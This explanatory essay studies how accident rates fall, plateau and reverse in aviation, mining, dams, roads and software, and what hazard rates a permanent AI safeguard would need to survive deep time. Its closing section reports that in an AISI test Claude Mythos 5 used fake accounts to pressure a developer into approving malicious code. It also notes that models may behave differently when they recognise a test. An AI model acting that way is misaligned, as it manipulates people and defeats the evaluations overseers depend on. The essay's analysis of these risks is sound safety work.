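Gilbert, Amalberti and colleagues (2007), in *Errors and Failures*, argue that safety is always one priority among several in a high-risk organisation, even when managers say it comes first. It can be right to stop making a technology safer. According to an article in The Conversation on transport risk, engineers could make railways much safer, but at a price that would push passengers onto more dangerous roads.

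Physical limits are hard to find in accident records, and some apparent limits result from people's choices. According to Amalberti and colleagues, the risk of death among mountaineers who have climbed more than three Himalayan peaks of 8,000 metres is above 1 in 30 and has been steady for more than 50 years. Ropes, clothing and weather forecasts have improved enormously in that time, but climbers have presumably used the improvements to attempt harder routes, much as some mine operators used roof bolts to save money.

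IATA's members and other airlines fly much the same aircraft in the same atmosphere, so the wide gap between their accident rates is also evidence against a physical limit on the world average. The gap is consistent with either of the other two causes.

If declines stall mainly because there are too few accidents to learn from, small systems should stall first. Norway's railways averaged fewer than one fatal train accident every two years, yet their overall accident rate fell faster after 1991 than before. This is a weak test, because Norway could copy equipment and lessons from larger railways. An industry with nobody to copy would be a better one.

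Information can also be missing when there are plenty of accidents, if investigators don't publish their reports or staff keep quiet. Amalberti and colleagues write that hospital staff in Florida began to report fewer adverse events after voters made hospitals' internal safety data public. If this kind of silence causes a plateau, protecting people who report mistakes could end the plateau even if accidents remain rare. If the cause is that there are too few accidents to learn from, that will be hard to prove, because there will also be too few to show whether the rate has stopped falling.

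## When accident rates rise again

The death rate on American roads reached a record low in 2014. By 2021 it was 28% higher, even though newer cars protected their occupants better than older ones. A reversal, or sustained rise after a decline, undoes some of the earlier progress, whereas a floor only prevents further progress.

### Telling a reversal from chance

A real rise is easy to distinguish from chance when the numbers are large. US road deaths rose from 32,744 in 2014 to 37,806 in 2016, an increase of 5,062, or about 19 standard errors. More driving explains about a third of the increase, and the rest is still far too large to be due to chance.

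Fatal accidents in a mature industry are much rarer. Suppose the risk doubles, and an analyst compares equal periods before and after. If the first period has n expected accidents, the second has 2n, and the difference in standard errors is

n / √(n + 2n) = √(n/3)

This reaches 2 only when n is 12, so an industry with one fatal accident a year would need twelve years of data both before and after the change to have an even chance of detecting that its risk had doubled. Britain's railways, at Evans's estimate of 0.17 fatal train accidents a year, would need about 70 years of data on each side.

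An unusually safe starting year can also make an ordinary year look like a reversal. IATA counted only one fatal accident in 2023, so almost any following year would have looked bad by comparison. The causes of accidents can be more informative than their number. Two crashes with the same unusual cause are good evidence of a new danger, even when two crashes with different causes would be weak evidence.

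### Forgetting

*These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) used records from 1983 to 2006 to study whether American coal mines learn from accidents. The sample covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents, according to BYU, Madsen's university. A fatal accident cut the chance of another at the same mine by about 85% for two years. The effect then faded, and over about the next three years the risk rose nearly sevenfold, back to its level before the accident.

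The 85% is probably less precise than it looks, because it depends on rather few repeat accidents. An average mine had a fatal accident once in 250 years, so if the 938 accidents had happened at average mines, only seven or eight would normally have been followed by another within two years. Mines with fatal accidents are probably larger and riskier than average, so the real number would be higher, but still small.

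Madsen's data could not show why the effect faded. One possible reason is that 37% of mining employees left their jobs each year. If everyone was equally likely to leave, 10% of the original staff would remain after five years. Extra inspections or lower output after an accident could produce the same pattern even if nobody forgot anything.

A fatal accident also reduced the risk at every other American mine by 2.5–3%. This small effect prevented far more accidents than the large one. The country had about 39 fatal coal accidents a year, so a 2.5% reduction prevents about one a year, while an 85% reduction at one average mine prevents less than 0.01 a year. The wider effect strengthened after three or four years, probably because of new regulation, and then also tapered off.

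The national death rate kept falling by about a quarter per decade throughout, so the lasting gains probably came from equipment and rules, which remain after the people who remember the accident have left.

### Accepting warning signs: Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke up during launch in January 1986 because hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had found eroded O-rings after earlier flights. In January 2003, insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and damaged its wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return two weeks later. Each accident killed seven astronauts.

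Engineers originally considered foam loss dangerous. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA*, the shuttle's heat shield was so fragile that pressing it lightly with a thumbnail could leave a mark. But Government Executive's *Warning Signals* (2004) lists six earlier foam losses of the same type, starting in 1983. NASA dismissed one in 1992 as an accepted risk and overlooked the next two. The sixth happened three months before Columbia's last launch, and NASA did not class it as an anomaly.

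Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes how each safe return from damaged shuttle flights made the next launch easier to approve, which she calls the normalization of deviance. After a flight with damage, the next often had little or none, which suggested that engineers had solved the problem. When damage became frequent, they took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as expected.

Six harmless foam losses were much weaker evidence of safety than NASA thought. Even if each loss had a 39% chance of destroying the shuttle, there would still be a 5% chance that all six were harmless.

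After Challenger, NASA reviewed its critical parts, began tracking anomalies and created a new safety office. But safety staff at each space centre still got their funding from the programmes they were checking. Budget cuts later reduced the number of safety staff, and a run of successful flights made the cuts seem reasonable. Vaughan warns that hindsight distorts this history, because nobody can count the accidents that the changes prevented.

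The shuttle's accident record shows no rise in the accident rate. NASA lost one shuttle in the first 25 flights and one in the next 88. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin 2011) used a model of the whole vehicle to estimate the risk at important points in the programme. The estimated risk barely improved over the first 25 flights and then fell in steps, mainly after the two disasters. It sometimes rose, for instance when NASA gave up safety margin for better performance, but by the end it had fallen almost tenfold.

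NASA's risk estimates for the early shuttle flights are high, at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, according to collectSPACE, a space-history site. At those odds, the chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger's last was only about 7%, so either NASA had been very lucky or the model overstates the early risk.

NASA stopped flying for more than two years after each shuttle loss. On the first flight after Columbia, in 2005, a one-pound piece of foam came off another part of Discovery's tank and missed the shuttle. "We were lucky," the programme's manager, Wayne Hale, said in *NASA's PAL Ramp Foam Problem a Lesson in Failure, Shuttle Chief Says*. NASA removed that part from later tanks and lost no more shuttles before retiring the fleet in 2011.

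### New technology in a mature system: the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 had been in service for almost fifty years when airlines began flying the MAX version in 2017. The MAX's engines were larger and sat further forward than those on earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. When a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the airflow, MCAS changed the angle of the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

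The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and did so again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise a trim fault and switch off the electric trim, and it left MCAS out of their manuals.

In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX with a faulty sensor crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The crew on the plane's previous flight had faced the same fault and saved the plane by switching off the trim. After the crash, the US regulator estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have as many as 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people.

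The 737 MAX had made roughly 650,000 flights by its second fatal crash, a rate of about 3 fatal crashes per million flights. The previous generation of 737s has had 0.16 hull losses per million. At that rate, the chance of two or more hull losses in 650,000 flights is about 1 in 200. The counts alone were fairly strong evidence that the MAX was less safe than its predecessor, and the crashes' shared cause made it conclusive.

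Regulators grounded the MAX within days of the second crash, and the United States let it fly again after 20 months. The new software compares both sensors, acts only once each time they show the nose too high, and can't overpower the pilots. It removed this danger, but Boeing had other weaknesses. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX because workers had not refitted its bolts, though nobody died.

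In world aviation as a whole, the trend did not reverse. From January 2018 to February 2020, a period that includes both crashes, the risk per boarding was still lower than in 2008–17. But the 737's long record had provided no evidence about MCAS, because the older versions didn't have it.

### Growth and cost pressure: mine-waste dams

Mines store tailings, the wet, finely ground rock left over from processing ore, behind dams that they raise as the waste accumulates. Unlike most reservoir dams, these dams get bigger as they age. The University of Waterloo's summary lists 303 reported failures from 1965 to 2020. The number of failures per year stayed roughly level while construction grew about fourfold, so failures became rarer relative to the number of dams. But the average failure has released more waste, roughly in proportion to the growth in waste production, and has done more damage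 downstream, especially since 2014.

In January 2019, a dam at an iron mine near Brumadinho in Brazil collapsed, and the waste buried the mine's offices and canteen. The collapse killed 270 people, about 13% of the 2,024 deaths from mine-waste dam failures in those 56 years. The owner, Vale, had stopped adding waste in 2016, and an auditor had certified the dam as stable a few months before it failed.

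The dam was an upstream dam, in which each new section of wall stands partly on waste already in place. This design is cheap because it needs the least building material, but wet waste can suddenly lose its strength and flow like a liquid. Another upstream dam, at Mariana, had failed in 2015 and killed 19 people, and Vale owned half of the company that ran that dam.

Growth explains the larger releases fairly directly, since bigger dams hold more waste. The evidence for cost pressure is less direct, mainly the continued use of upstream dams. A week after the Brumadinho dam failed, ICOLD offered to help review the safety criteria for mine-waste dams, including upstream dams. Brazil soon banned upstream dams, and in 2020 the mining industry, investors and the United Nations agreed on a global standard. Existing dams take years to make safe, and large failures have continued, such as the one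 at Jagersfontein in South Africa in 2022. It is too early to tell whether the harm has begun to fall.

### Changed behaviour: American roads

From 1975 to 2014, the US road death rate fell by about 3% a year. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, gives the rates since then.

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles |
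|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2016 | 37,806 | 1.19 |
| 2019 | 36,355 | 1.11 |
| 2020 | 39,007 | 1.34 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2023 | 41,025 | 1.26 |
| 2025 | 36,640 | 1.10 |

The road death rate rose 10% in the two years after 2014 and then fell most of the way back by 2019. The pandemic caused a larger rise. In the second quarter of 2020, the rate was 31% higher than a year earlier, which undid about nine years of progress at the old pace. The cars were practically the same, but the roads were emptier, people drove faster, and more of those who died had been drinking or weren't wearing seat belts. Driving had nearly returned to its earlier level by 2021, but the death rate stayed high, so empty roads can't be the whole explanation.

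US traffic deaths began falling in the second quarter of 2022. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026) reports 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the first half of 2026, compared with 1.05 a year earlier and about 1.01 in the first half of 2014. It promotes a federal safety programme launched in 2026, but the decline began four years earlier, and nobody has clearly established why.

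Since 2021 the rate has fallen by more than 5% a year, faster than before 2014, but it has only just returned to its 2014 level. If the earlier decline had continued, the rate in 2025 would have been about 0.77 instead of 1.10. Even compared with a constant 2014 rate, the two reversals led to about 47,000 additional deaths by the end of 2025.

### Rasmussen's account of drift

Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) offers a general explanation for why safe organisations become dangerous. An organisation has to avoid bankruptcy, keep the workload bearable and stay within the limits of safe operation. Managers try to cut costs, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs. Both usually notice quickly when they save money or effort, but they may not notice a loss of safety margin until there is an accident. Many small, sensible changes gradually move the organisation toward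 the limits of safe operation.

Backup systems can hide this drift. If a plant has three layers of protection and one crew disables a layer to save time, nothing happens, and the shortcut seems harmless. People in another department may weaken a second layer without knowing about the first. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traces the accident to separate decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passengers, berths and timetable. He argues that if one trigger is prevented in such a system, another will probably cause the accident later.

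Safety campaigns counter the drift toward unsafe practice only while they last. Adding a safety margin may not help either, because people tend to use it up, as some mine operators did with the margin that roof bolts provided. Rasmussen prefers to show people where the limit of safe operation is and let them practise dealing with it.

Vaughan's history of the shuttle is good evidence that drift happens, because it follows the decisions year by year. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces drift in a computer simulation, which shows that the theory is coherent but not that drift is common in real organisations.

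Rasmussen's examples, which include Bhopal and Chernobyl, are all disasters. Anyone who looks back from a disaster will find cut corners, but organisations that never had a disaster may have cut just as many. The Flight Safety Foundation describes drift as movement in either direction, so an airline's everyday practice can also become safer. *The Emperor has no clothes* (2022) argues that no peer-reviewed evidence shows whether the "New View" of safety, a school that includes prominent writers on drift, is right or improves safety. A fair test of drift would measure safety margins at many organisations for years, before anyone knew which would have accidents.

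Drift is a poor forecast for whole industries. Airlines have been under cost pressure for half a century, yet their death rate has fallen about 39-fold. Regulators, engineers and investigators have usually more than offset that pressure. Drift is a more convincing description of what happens when their resistance weakens, as it did at NASA after the budget cuts.

### What a reversal adds to the total risk

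Suppose a system has a 1% chance of failing in its first year, and this hazard halves every nine years, as the risk of flying has. The cumulative hazard over all future time is the starting rate times 9/0.693, or about 0.13, so the system has an 88% chance of never failing.

Now suppose that the hazard immediately jumps to twice its expected path for five years and then returns to that path. The addition is

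0.01 × (9/0.693) × (1 − 2^(−5/9)) ≈ 0.042

which raises the total by 32%. The damage is greater if the hazard does not return to the old path.

| Reversal | Cumulative hazard | Increase | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.130 | | 88% |
| Twice the old path for five years, then back to it | 0.171 | 32% | 84% |
| Twice the old path permanently | 0.260 | 100% | 77% |
| Climbs from 1% to 2% over five years, then halves every nine years again | 0.332 | 156% | 72% |

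The same reversals would add half as much to the cumulative hazard if they began nine years later, because the hazard rate would already have halved. But reversals may happen more than once. If the hazard rate doubles over five years, it takes another nine to fall back to where it was. If this cycle repeated every 14 years, the system would make no lasting progress and its cumulative hazard would grow without limit. American roads followed a milder version of this pattern between 2014 and 2026.

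When an industry's accident rate rises again, the extra accidents often help to end the rise. The second MAX crash led to the grounding, and Brumadinho led to Brazil's ban. A system that can fail only once gives no such warning. In the example, a system at twice its expected hazard still has a 92% chance of lasting the five years without failing, compared with 96% at the expected hazard. Five years without a failure would therefore be almost no evidence that its hazard was still falling.

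## How small a hazard rate must be for survival over deep time

A system whose yearly hazard starts at 1% and halves every nine years is about as likely to last a billion years as to last a century. If the hazard instead stops falling at one in a million a year, the system's chance of lasting a century barely changes, but it has practically no chance of lasting a billion years. Survival over deep time depends mainly on whether the yearly hazards add up to a finite total.

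### Adding up each kind of decline

The cumulative hazard H, which sets the chance of survival e^(−H), takes a simple form for an exponential decline that starts at h₀ and falls at speed c:

H = (h₀ / c) · (1 − e^(−cT))

As T grows, the bracket approaches 1, so H never exceeds h₀/c. In the earlier example, where the hazard starts at 1% a year and halves every nine years, the total is 0.13, which gives an 88% chance of never failing. Half of that total comes in the first nine years and 99.9% in the first ninety. If the hazard instead halved every 28 years, as the failure rate of large dams has, the total would be 0.40 and the chance of never failing would be 67%.

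A floor, f, in the hazard rate adds f · T to the total hazard over T years, and this part keeps growing. At a floor of one in a million a year, half of such systems are lost in about 690,000 years (0.693 divided by f). The floor may come entirely from outside the system. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth perhaps once in 100 million years, which sets a floor of about 1 in 100 million a year for anything that can neither survive the impact nor prevent it.

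For a power law in elapsed time, we can write the hazard as

h(t) = h₀ · (1 + t/τ)^(−b)

where τ is a timescale, here ten years. With b = 1, the hazard is half its starting value after ten years and an eleventh of it after a hundred. If b is greater than 1, the total hazard approaches a limit of h₀ · τ / (b − 1). If b is exactly 1, the total is h₀ · τ · ln(1 + T/τ), which has no limit but grows very slowly. Below 1 it grows much faster.

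The table gives the chance of survival for hazards that all start at 1% a year.

| How the hazard changes | 1,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 1 in 22,000 | practically zero | practically zero |
| Halves every nine years | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| The same, but with a floor of 1 in a million | 88% | 32% | practically zero |
| Power law, b = 2 | 91% | 90% | 90% |
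| Power law, b = 1 | 63% | 32% | 16% |
| Power law, b = 0.5 | 16% | practically zero | practically zero |

Fifty years of data would not be enough to tell the second row from the third, because the two hazard rates would still be almost the same. By then the hazard has fallen to about 1 in 4,700 a year, and a floor of one in a million changes it by only half a percent.

Engineers usually see exponents below 1. NIST gives a typical range of 0.3 to 0.6 for test programmes, so a safeguard that improved like ordinary equipment under test would eventually fail. It would do better if experience with it grew exponentially, but only while that growth continued.

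An analyst who doesn't know which row applies should average the chances of survival, not the hazards. If the second and third rows are equally likely, the chance of lasting a billion years is half of 88%, or 44%. Averaging the two hazards would give a floor of 1 in 2 million a year and practically no chance of survival, which is far too pessimistic. Over very long periods, nearly all of the chance of survival comes from the possibility that there is no floor.

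### The required rates

A 90% chance of survival allows a total hazard of 0.105 over the whole period, because e^(−0.105) is 0.9. If the hazard rate is constant, it can therefore be at most about 1 in 10 million a year for a period of a million years, or 1 in 10 billion a year for a billion years. A 50% chance of survival would allow a rate 6.6 times as high, while a 99% chance would require one about a tenth as high.

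The early years count against the same allowance. A system with a hazard rate of 1% a year uses up the whole 0.105 in ten and a half years, and no later improvement can bring its chance of survival, as calculated at the start, back above 90%.

### The lowest rates engineers have specified or achieved

For airliners, the usual design target is less than one "catastrophic failure condition" per billion flight hours. A system that barely met this target and ran continuously would have a hazard rate of about 9 in a million per year, and only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of lasting a million years.

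The target is reasonable for its purpose. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a chance of about 10% that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have at least one such failure over 30 years. It also cites a much stricter requirement of less than one failure per trillion hours for a safety-critical processor on urban trains.

The next table converts several rates to yearly hazards. The last column assumes each hazard stays constant. For the observed airliner rate, it also assumes flights last two hours on average.

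| System | Kind of figure | Hazard per year | Half have failed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban train processor | Target | 1 in 114 million | 79 million years |
| AP1000 reactor, core damage | Calculated | 1 in 2 million | 1.4 million years |
| Airliner flown non-stop, one catastrophic failure condition | Target | 1 in 114,000 | 79,000 years |
| Top-grade safety electronics (standard IEC 61508) | Target | 1 in 11,000 | 7,900 years |
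| Large dams over five years old, 2001–18 | Observed | 1 in 18,000 | 12,000 years |
| Power reactors, core melt | Observed | 1 in 4,750 | 3,300 years |
| Airliner flown non-stop, any fatal accident | Observed | 1 in 1,300 | 900 years |

Only the train processor's target is strict enough for a 90% chance of lasting a million years, and nothing in the table is strict enough for a billion years. The best observed rate, for dams, is about 500 times too high for a million years. Engineers may be able to do better, since nobody has tried to build a dam that lasts a million years or would have paid for one. But the required rates are far outside experience.

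The two airliner rows differ by a factor of almost 90, partly because the target covers only one way of losing an aircraft. To set the target, regulators started from about one serious accident per million flight hours, attributed a tenth of those accidents to failed systems, and divided the result among roughly 100 possible catastrophic conditions. An aircraft that only just met the target for all 100 conditions would suffer one such failure per 10 million hours, which is close to the observed rate of fatal accidents from all causes. Likewise, a very low failure rate for one component of a permanent safeguard is little evidence of how reliable the whole safeguard is.

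An achieved rate can also look excellent until the first large failure. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year until 15 January 1990. That day, a fault in a software update installed on all of AT&T's long-distance switches disrupted the network for about nine hours, as much downtime as the requirement allowed over 180 years.

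### Counting halvings

To fall from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 10 billion a year, a ten-million-fold drop, a rate would have to be halved about 23 times. The table compares this with the long records, using data from MIT, MSHA, ICOLD, and Roberts and colleagues.

| Record | Fall | Halvings | Years taken | Years for 23 halvings at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World aviation, deaths per boarding, 1968–77 to 2018–22 | 39-fold | 5.3 | 48 | 210 |
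| US coal, deaths per miner, 1907 to 2016–25 | 34-fold | 5.1 | 113 | 520 |
| Large dams, failures per dam-year, 1901–25 to 2001–18 | 11-fold | 3.5 | 97 | 640 |
| British work, deaths per worker, 1900 to 2010–19 | 52-fold | 5.7 | 115 | 470 |

The main obstacle is sustaining the improvement, not its pace, because a few centuries is almost nothing in deep time. If a safeguard started at 1 in 1,000 and improved as slowly as dams have, its total hazard would be only about 0.04, provided the improvement never stopped. But no record in the table has reached six halvings. A safeguard that started at 1 in 1,000 and stopped improving after 5.7 halvings would have a hazard of about 1 in 52,000 a year, and half of such safeguards would fail within 36,000 years.

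Surviving a million years requires fewer halvings, about 13 from the same starting hazard, but that is still more than twice as many as in the longest record. Each tenfold reduction in the starting hazard lowers the number required by 3.3.

Technologies do sometimes improve this much. The number of transistors on a chip, for example, has doubled more than 25 times since 1971. But chip makers could measure each improvement within months and sell it, whereas a fall in hazard from 1 in a billion a year to 1 in 2 billion is hard to measure, and few customers would notice it.

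### Why testing cannot demonstrate such rates

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long a test would take for a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a computer fails on average once in 10 billion hours. The expected time until the first failure is that figure divided by the number of units on test:

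- one unit: about 1.1 million years
- 100 units: about 11,400 years
- 10,000 units: 114 years

Even then, a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

Showing with 95% confidence that a hazard rate is below 1 in 10 million a year takes 30 million system-years without a failure, according to the 3/n rule. A million copies could provide that in 30 years, but only if they failed independently and faced the same conditions as the real system. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10 billion a year would take 30 billion system-years without a failure.

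Littlewood and Strigini approach the problem through Bayesian statistics, which start from an observer's prior beliefs and update them with evidence. For an observer with practically no prior knowledge, a system that has run for time t₀ without failing has a chance of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for a further time t. The odds of its lasting as long again are therefore 50:50. After a perfect century, the chance of another million years is 1 in 10,000.

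This is a power law with b = 1, but it describes the observer's estimate rather than any improvement in the system. The longer a system lasts, the more likely it is that its hazard rate was low from the start.

Strong prior beliefs would give a better answer, but they need their own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini find that an observer who has tested a program for only a thousand hours cannot conclude that it will typically run for a million unless they essentially believed it beforehand. The developer's record offers limited support. If a method has produced a good enough system in all of n earlier projects, their formula puts the chance that it will do so again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give only 92%, assuming the new project is similar to the old ones.

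Testing usually leads to repairs, so a program might become reliable enough before anyone could measure how reliable it was. But the improvement slows as the faults that cause frequent failures disappear. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examine, total testing time rose almost twelvefold while the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. That implies that mean time to failure grew roughly as testing time to the power of 0.53, well below proportional growth. They also cite a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

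Butler and Finelli extrapolate a similar decline. In one experimental program, each repair cut the failure rate about fourfold. If that continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the flight computer's requirement, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Across six programs, the estimated time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

These forecasts assume perfect repairs. According to Littlewood and Strigini, reliability in some large systems eventually stops improving because each fix is as likely to introduce a serious fault as to remove one. A floor on software's failure rate could plausibly arise this way, and more repair work would not remove it.

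If three teams write separate programs and the system uses the majority answer, it fails only when at least two programs are wrong at once. Suppose each program gives a wrong answer once in a million runs and the system runs once a second. If errors are independent, the system fails about once every 90 million hours. If they aren't, Butler and Finelli calculate that the probability of failure could be as high as about 1% per hour.

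Experiments have found that errors in separately written programs are correlated. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so where one programmer makes a mistake, another is likely to make one too. Using separate versions still improved reliability, but by much less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest.

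Butler and Finelli give an example in which programs fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Even a century of testing would probably show no joint failure.

These limits are less severe for a system that acts rarely, because testers can feed it inputs faster than it would receive them in use. Butler and Finelli's flight computer receives ten inputs a second. If it received only one a day, and each could be tested in a tenth of a second, the million-year test would take 1.3 years. But a system that acts rarely usually does more work each time, and the testers need to know the correct answer for every input.

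Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that simulation now makes very large numbers of tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and the results are checked correctly, rather than how many tests can be run. Littlewood and Strigini also deny setting a universal numerical limit, because what can be demonstrated depends on the system and the evidence.

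Requirements have meanwhile become stricter. They report that Britain's Sizewell B reactor needed a protection system that would fail at most once in 10 million demands, whereas the proposed UK version of the EPR reactor needed one that would fail at most once in a billion. In 1993 they cited draft British guidance that nobody should assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms have to make up the difference between that limit and the requirements.

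### Evidence that a system has no dangerous faults

*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) builds on the earlier point that a program with a 90% chance of having no dangerous faults has at least a 90% chance of surviving any period. This reasoning is the best way around the testing limit, because it doesn't require measuring a rate of one in 10 billion.

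Testing can then add confidence for the near future. Suppose a car's safety system has a 50% chance of being fault-free, and a fleet runs for a year without a failure. Strigini and Povyakalo calculate that the chance of another year without failure is above 80%, even under the worst-case assumption about what faults the system might have. The guaranteed chance is lower for longer periods and eventually falls back to 50%, because the system might contain a fault too rare for a year's driving to reveal.

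A claim of survival over deep time therefore needs evidence that dangerous faults are absent. Mathematical proof can provide some of that evidence. Littlewood and Strigini accept that better techniques can greatly reduce errors in proofs, but a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a supposedly proved property turned out to be false.

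The approach is most convincing for a small program with a fixed job. A program that is fault-free under one set of conditions may not be under another, and hardware can still break. A product that has run for decades without failing may still contain a fault that nobody has triggered.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the lowest chance of future success consistent with an assessor's partial beliefs and a record that may include failures. They note earlier findings that even small departures from the usual assumption of independent tests can change the answer significantly.

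### Yucca Mountain's million-year standard

At least one regulator has written a safety standard for deep time. In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited radiation from a planned nuclear waste repository under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. For 10,000 years, the repository could expose a person living nearby to no more than 15 millirem a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain*.

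The National Academy of Sciences had recommended limiting exposure at the time of peak risk, which could come much later than 10,000 years. According to the EPA's account of the standard, a federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that the 10,000-year cut-off was inconsistent with that advice. The final rule, EPA (2008), kept the original limit for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 100 millirem a year from then up to a million years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the new limit in *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009).

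The standard allows for some radiation escaping from the repository and limits the harm. By the usual estimate of a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert (100,000 millirem), a dose of 100 millirem adds a risk of about 1 in 20,000 for each year of exposure. That would be far too high for a permanent safeguard's yearly chance of failure, but a leak at Yucca Mountain would affect people nearby and wouldn't end humanity's future.

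Nuclear waste also becomes less radioactive without any work by engineers, whereas no physical law makes a machine's hazard rate fall. The amount of plutonium-239 halves every 24,000 years, or about 41 times in a million years. Some other isotopes last longer, but each of them also decays exponentially.

Nobody can test a repository for a million years either, so the EPA judges compliance from projections of how the site will perform. Geologists can base these projections partly on rocks that are already millions of years old. But the Academy found no scientific basis for predicting human behaviour thousands of years ahead, so the rule has separate criteria for cases in which someone breaks into the repository.

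Human decisions changed the Yucca Mountain project long before any geological change did. *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste* (Patteson, 2026) describes the site as unfinished and abandoned nearly 40 years after its designation. In August 2026, Nevada's Democratic senators prepared a bill to block it permanently, and *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that the bill was in line with the White House's plan for nuclear waste.

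## What accident records can and cannot show about a permanent AI safeguard

Aircraft, trains and dams became much safer because people kept working on them for decades. By analogy, a permanent AI safeguard that people work on just as hard should become much safer too. But it would meet only some of the conditions under which those industries improved. They had many similar units in service, survived and investigated their failures, answered to outside regulators, and did much the same job from one decade to the next.

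### Conditions behind the past declines

Large numbers are the easiest condition to meet. Airlines make so many flights that even rare faults can show up, and a repair that works on one aircraft can be made on thousands. A software safeguard could have as many copies as its builders could afford to run. But identical copies tend to make identical mistakes, so their failures would be less varied, and American airlines learned more when their accidents had varied causes.

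Surviving failures is the hardest requirement for a permanent safeguard to meet. Aviation survived the 737 MAX crashes, but a permanent safeguard could not survive failing as a whole. It could still learn from small failures, such as one copy misjudging a threat that the others handle. But in American nuclear power, minor events became rarer much faster than serious precursors did.

Builders could instead delay making the safeguard permanent. If people supervised it for its first 30 years and could still replace it, it would be an ordinary technology during that time. At aviation's pace, its hazard would fall about tenfold before it became permanent. Accident records are reasonable evidence for that kind of forecast, but poor evidence that the decline would continue afterward, when one of the main reasons for it would disappear.

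Regulators have often acted when companies had not. They grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, though only after the second crash, and a federal law helped end the plateau in American coal mining. A safeguard with the final say over human affairs would have nobody above it to step in. People could keep the power to correct it or switch it off, but its survival would then depend on them too, and the total hazard would include the chance that somebody used the switch wrongly or seized it.

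Outside checks on AI companies are still weak. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but this is a weaker check than an air crash investigation, where investigators examine the wreckage themselves and the airline has no veto.

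An airliner's task has hardly changed since the 1960s, and neither have hazards such as mountains. A safeguard would face threats from technologies that don't exist yet, including other AI systems. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the AI abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Unlike an airline, however, a safeguard might be able to make its own task more stable by restricting dangerous research to slow these changes.

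### Substitutes for the missing conditions

Simulation lets a system fail without harming anyone. In June 2026 OpenAI described a way to predict a model's behaviour before release by simulating about 1.3 million conversations. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, the predictions were typically off by a factor of only 1.5, and the lowest rate the method could measure was about 1 in 200,000 messages. That is useful for an ordinary product, but a permanent safeguard would need a much lower failure rate. To keep its yearly hazard to 1 in 10 million, a safeguard that made a million decisions a year could make a catastrophic mistake in no more than one decision in 10 trillion, which is 50 million times lower than the lowest rate the simulation could measure.

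Unlike an aircraft part, an AI system may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they did so because of better training or because they were aware of the evaluation.

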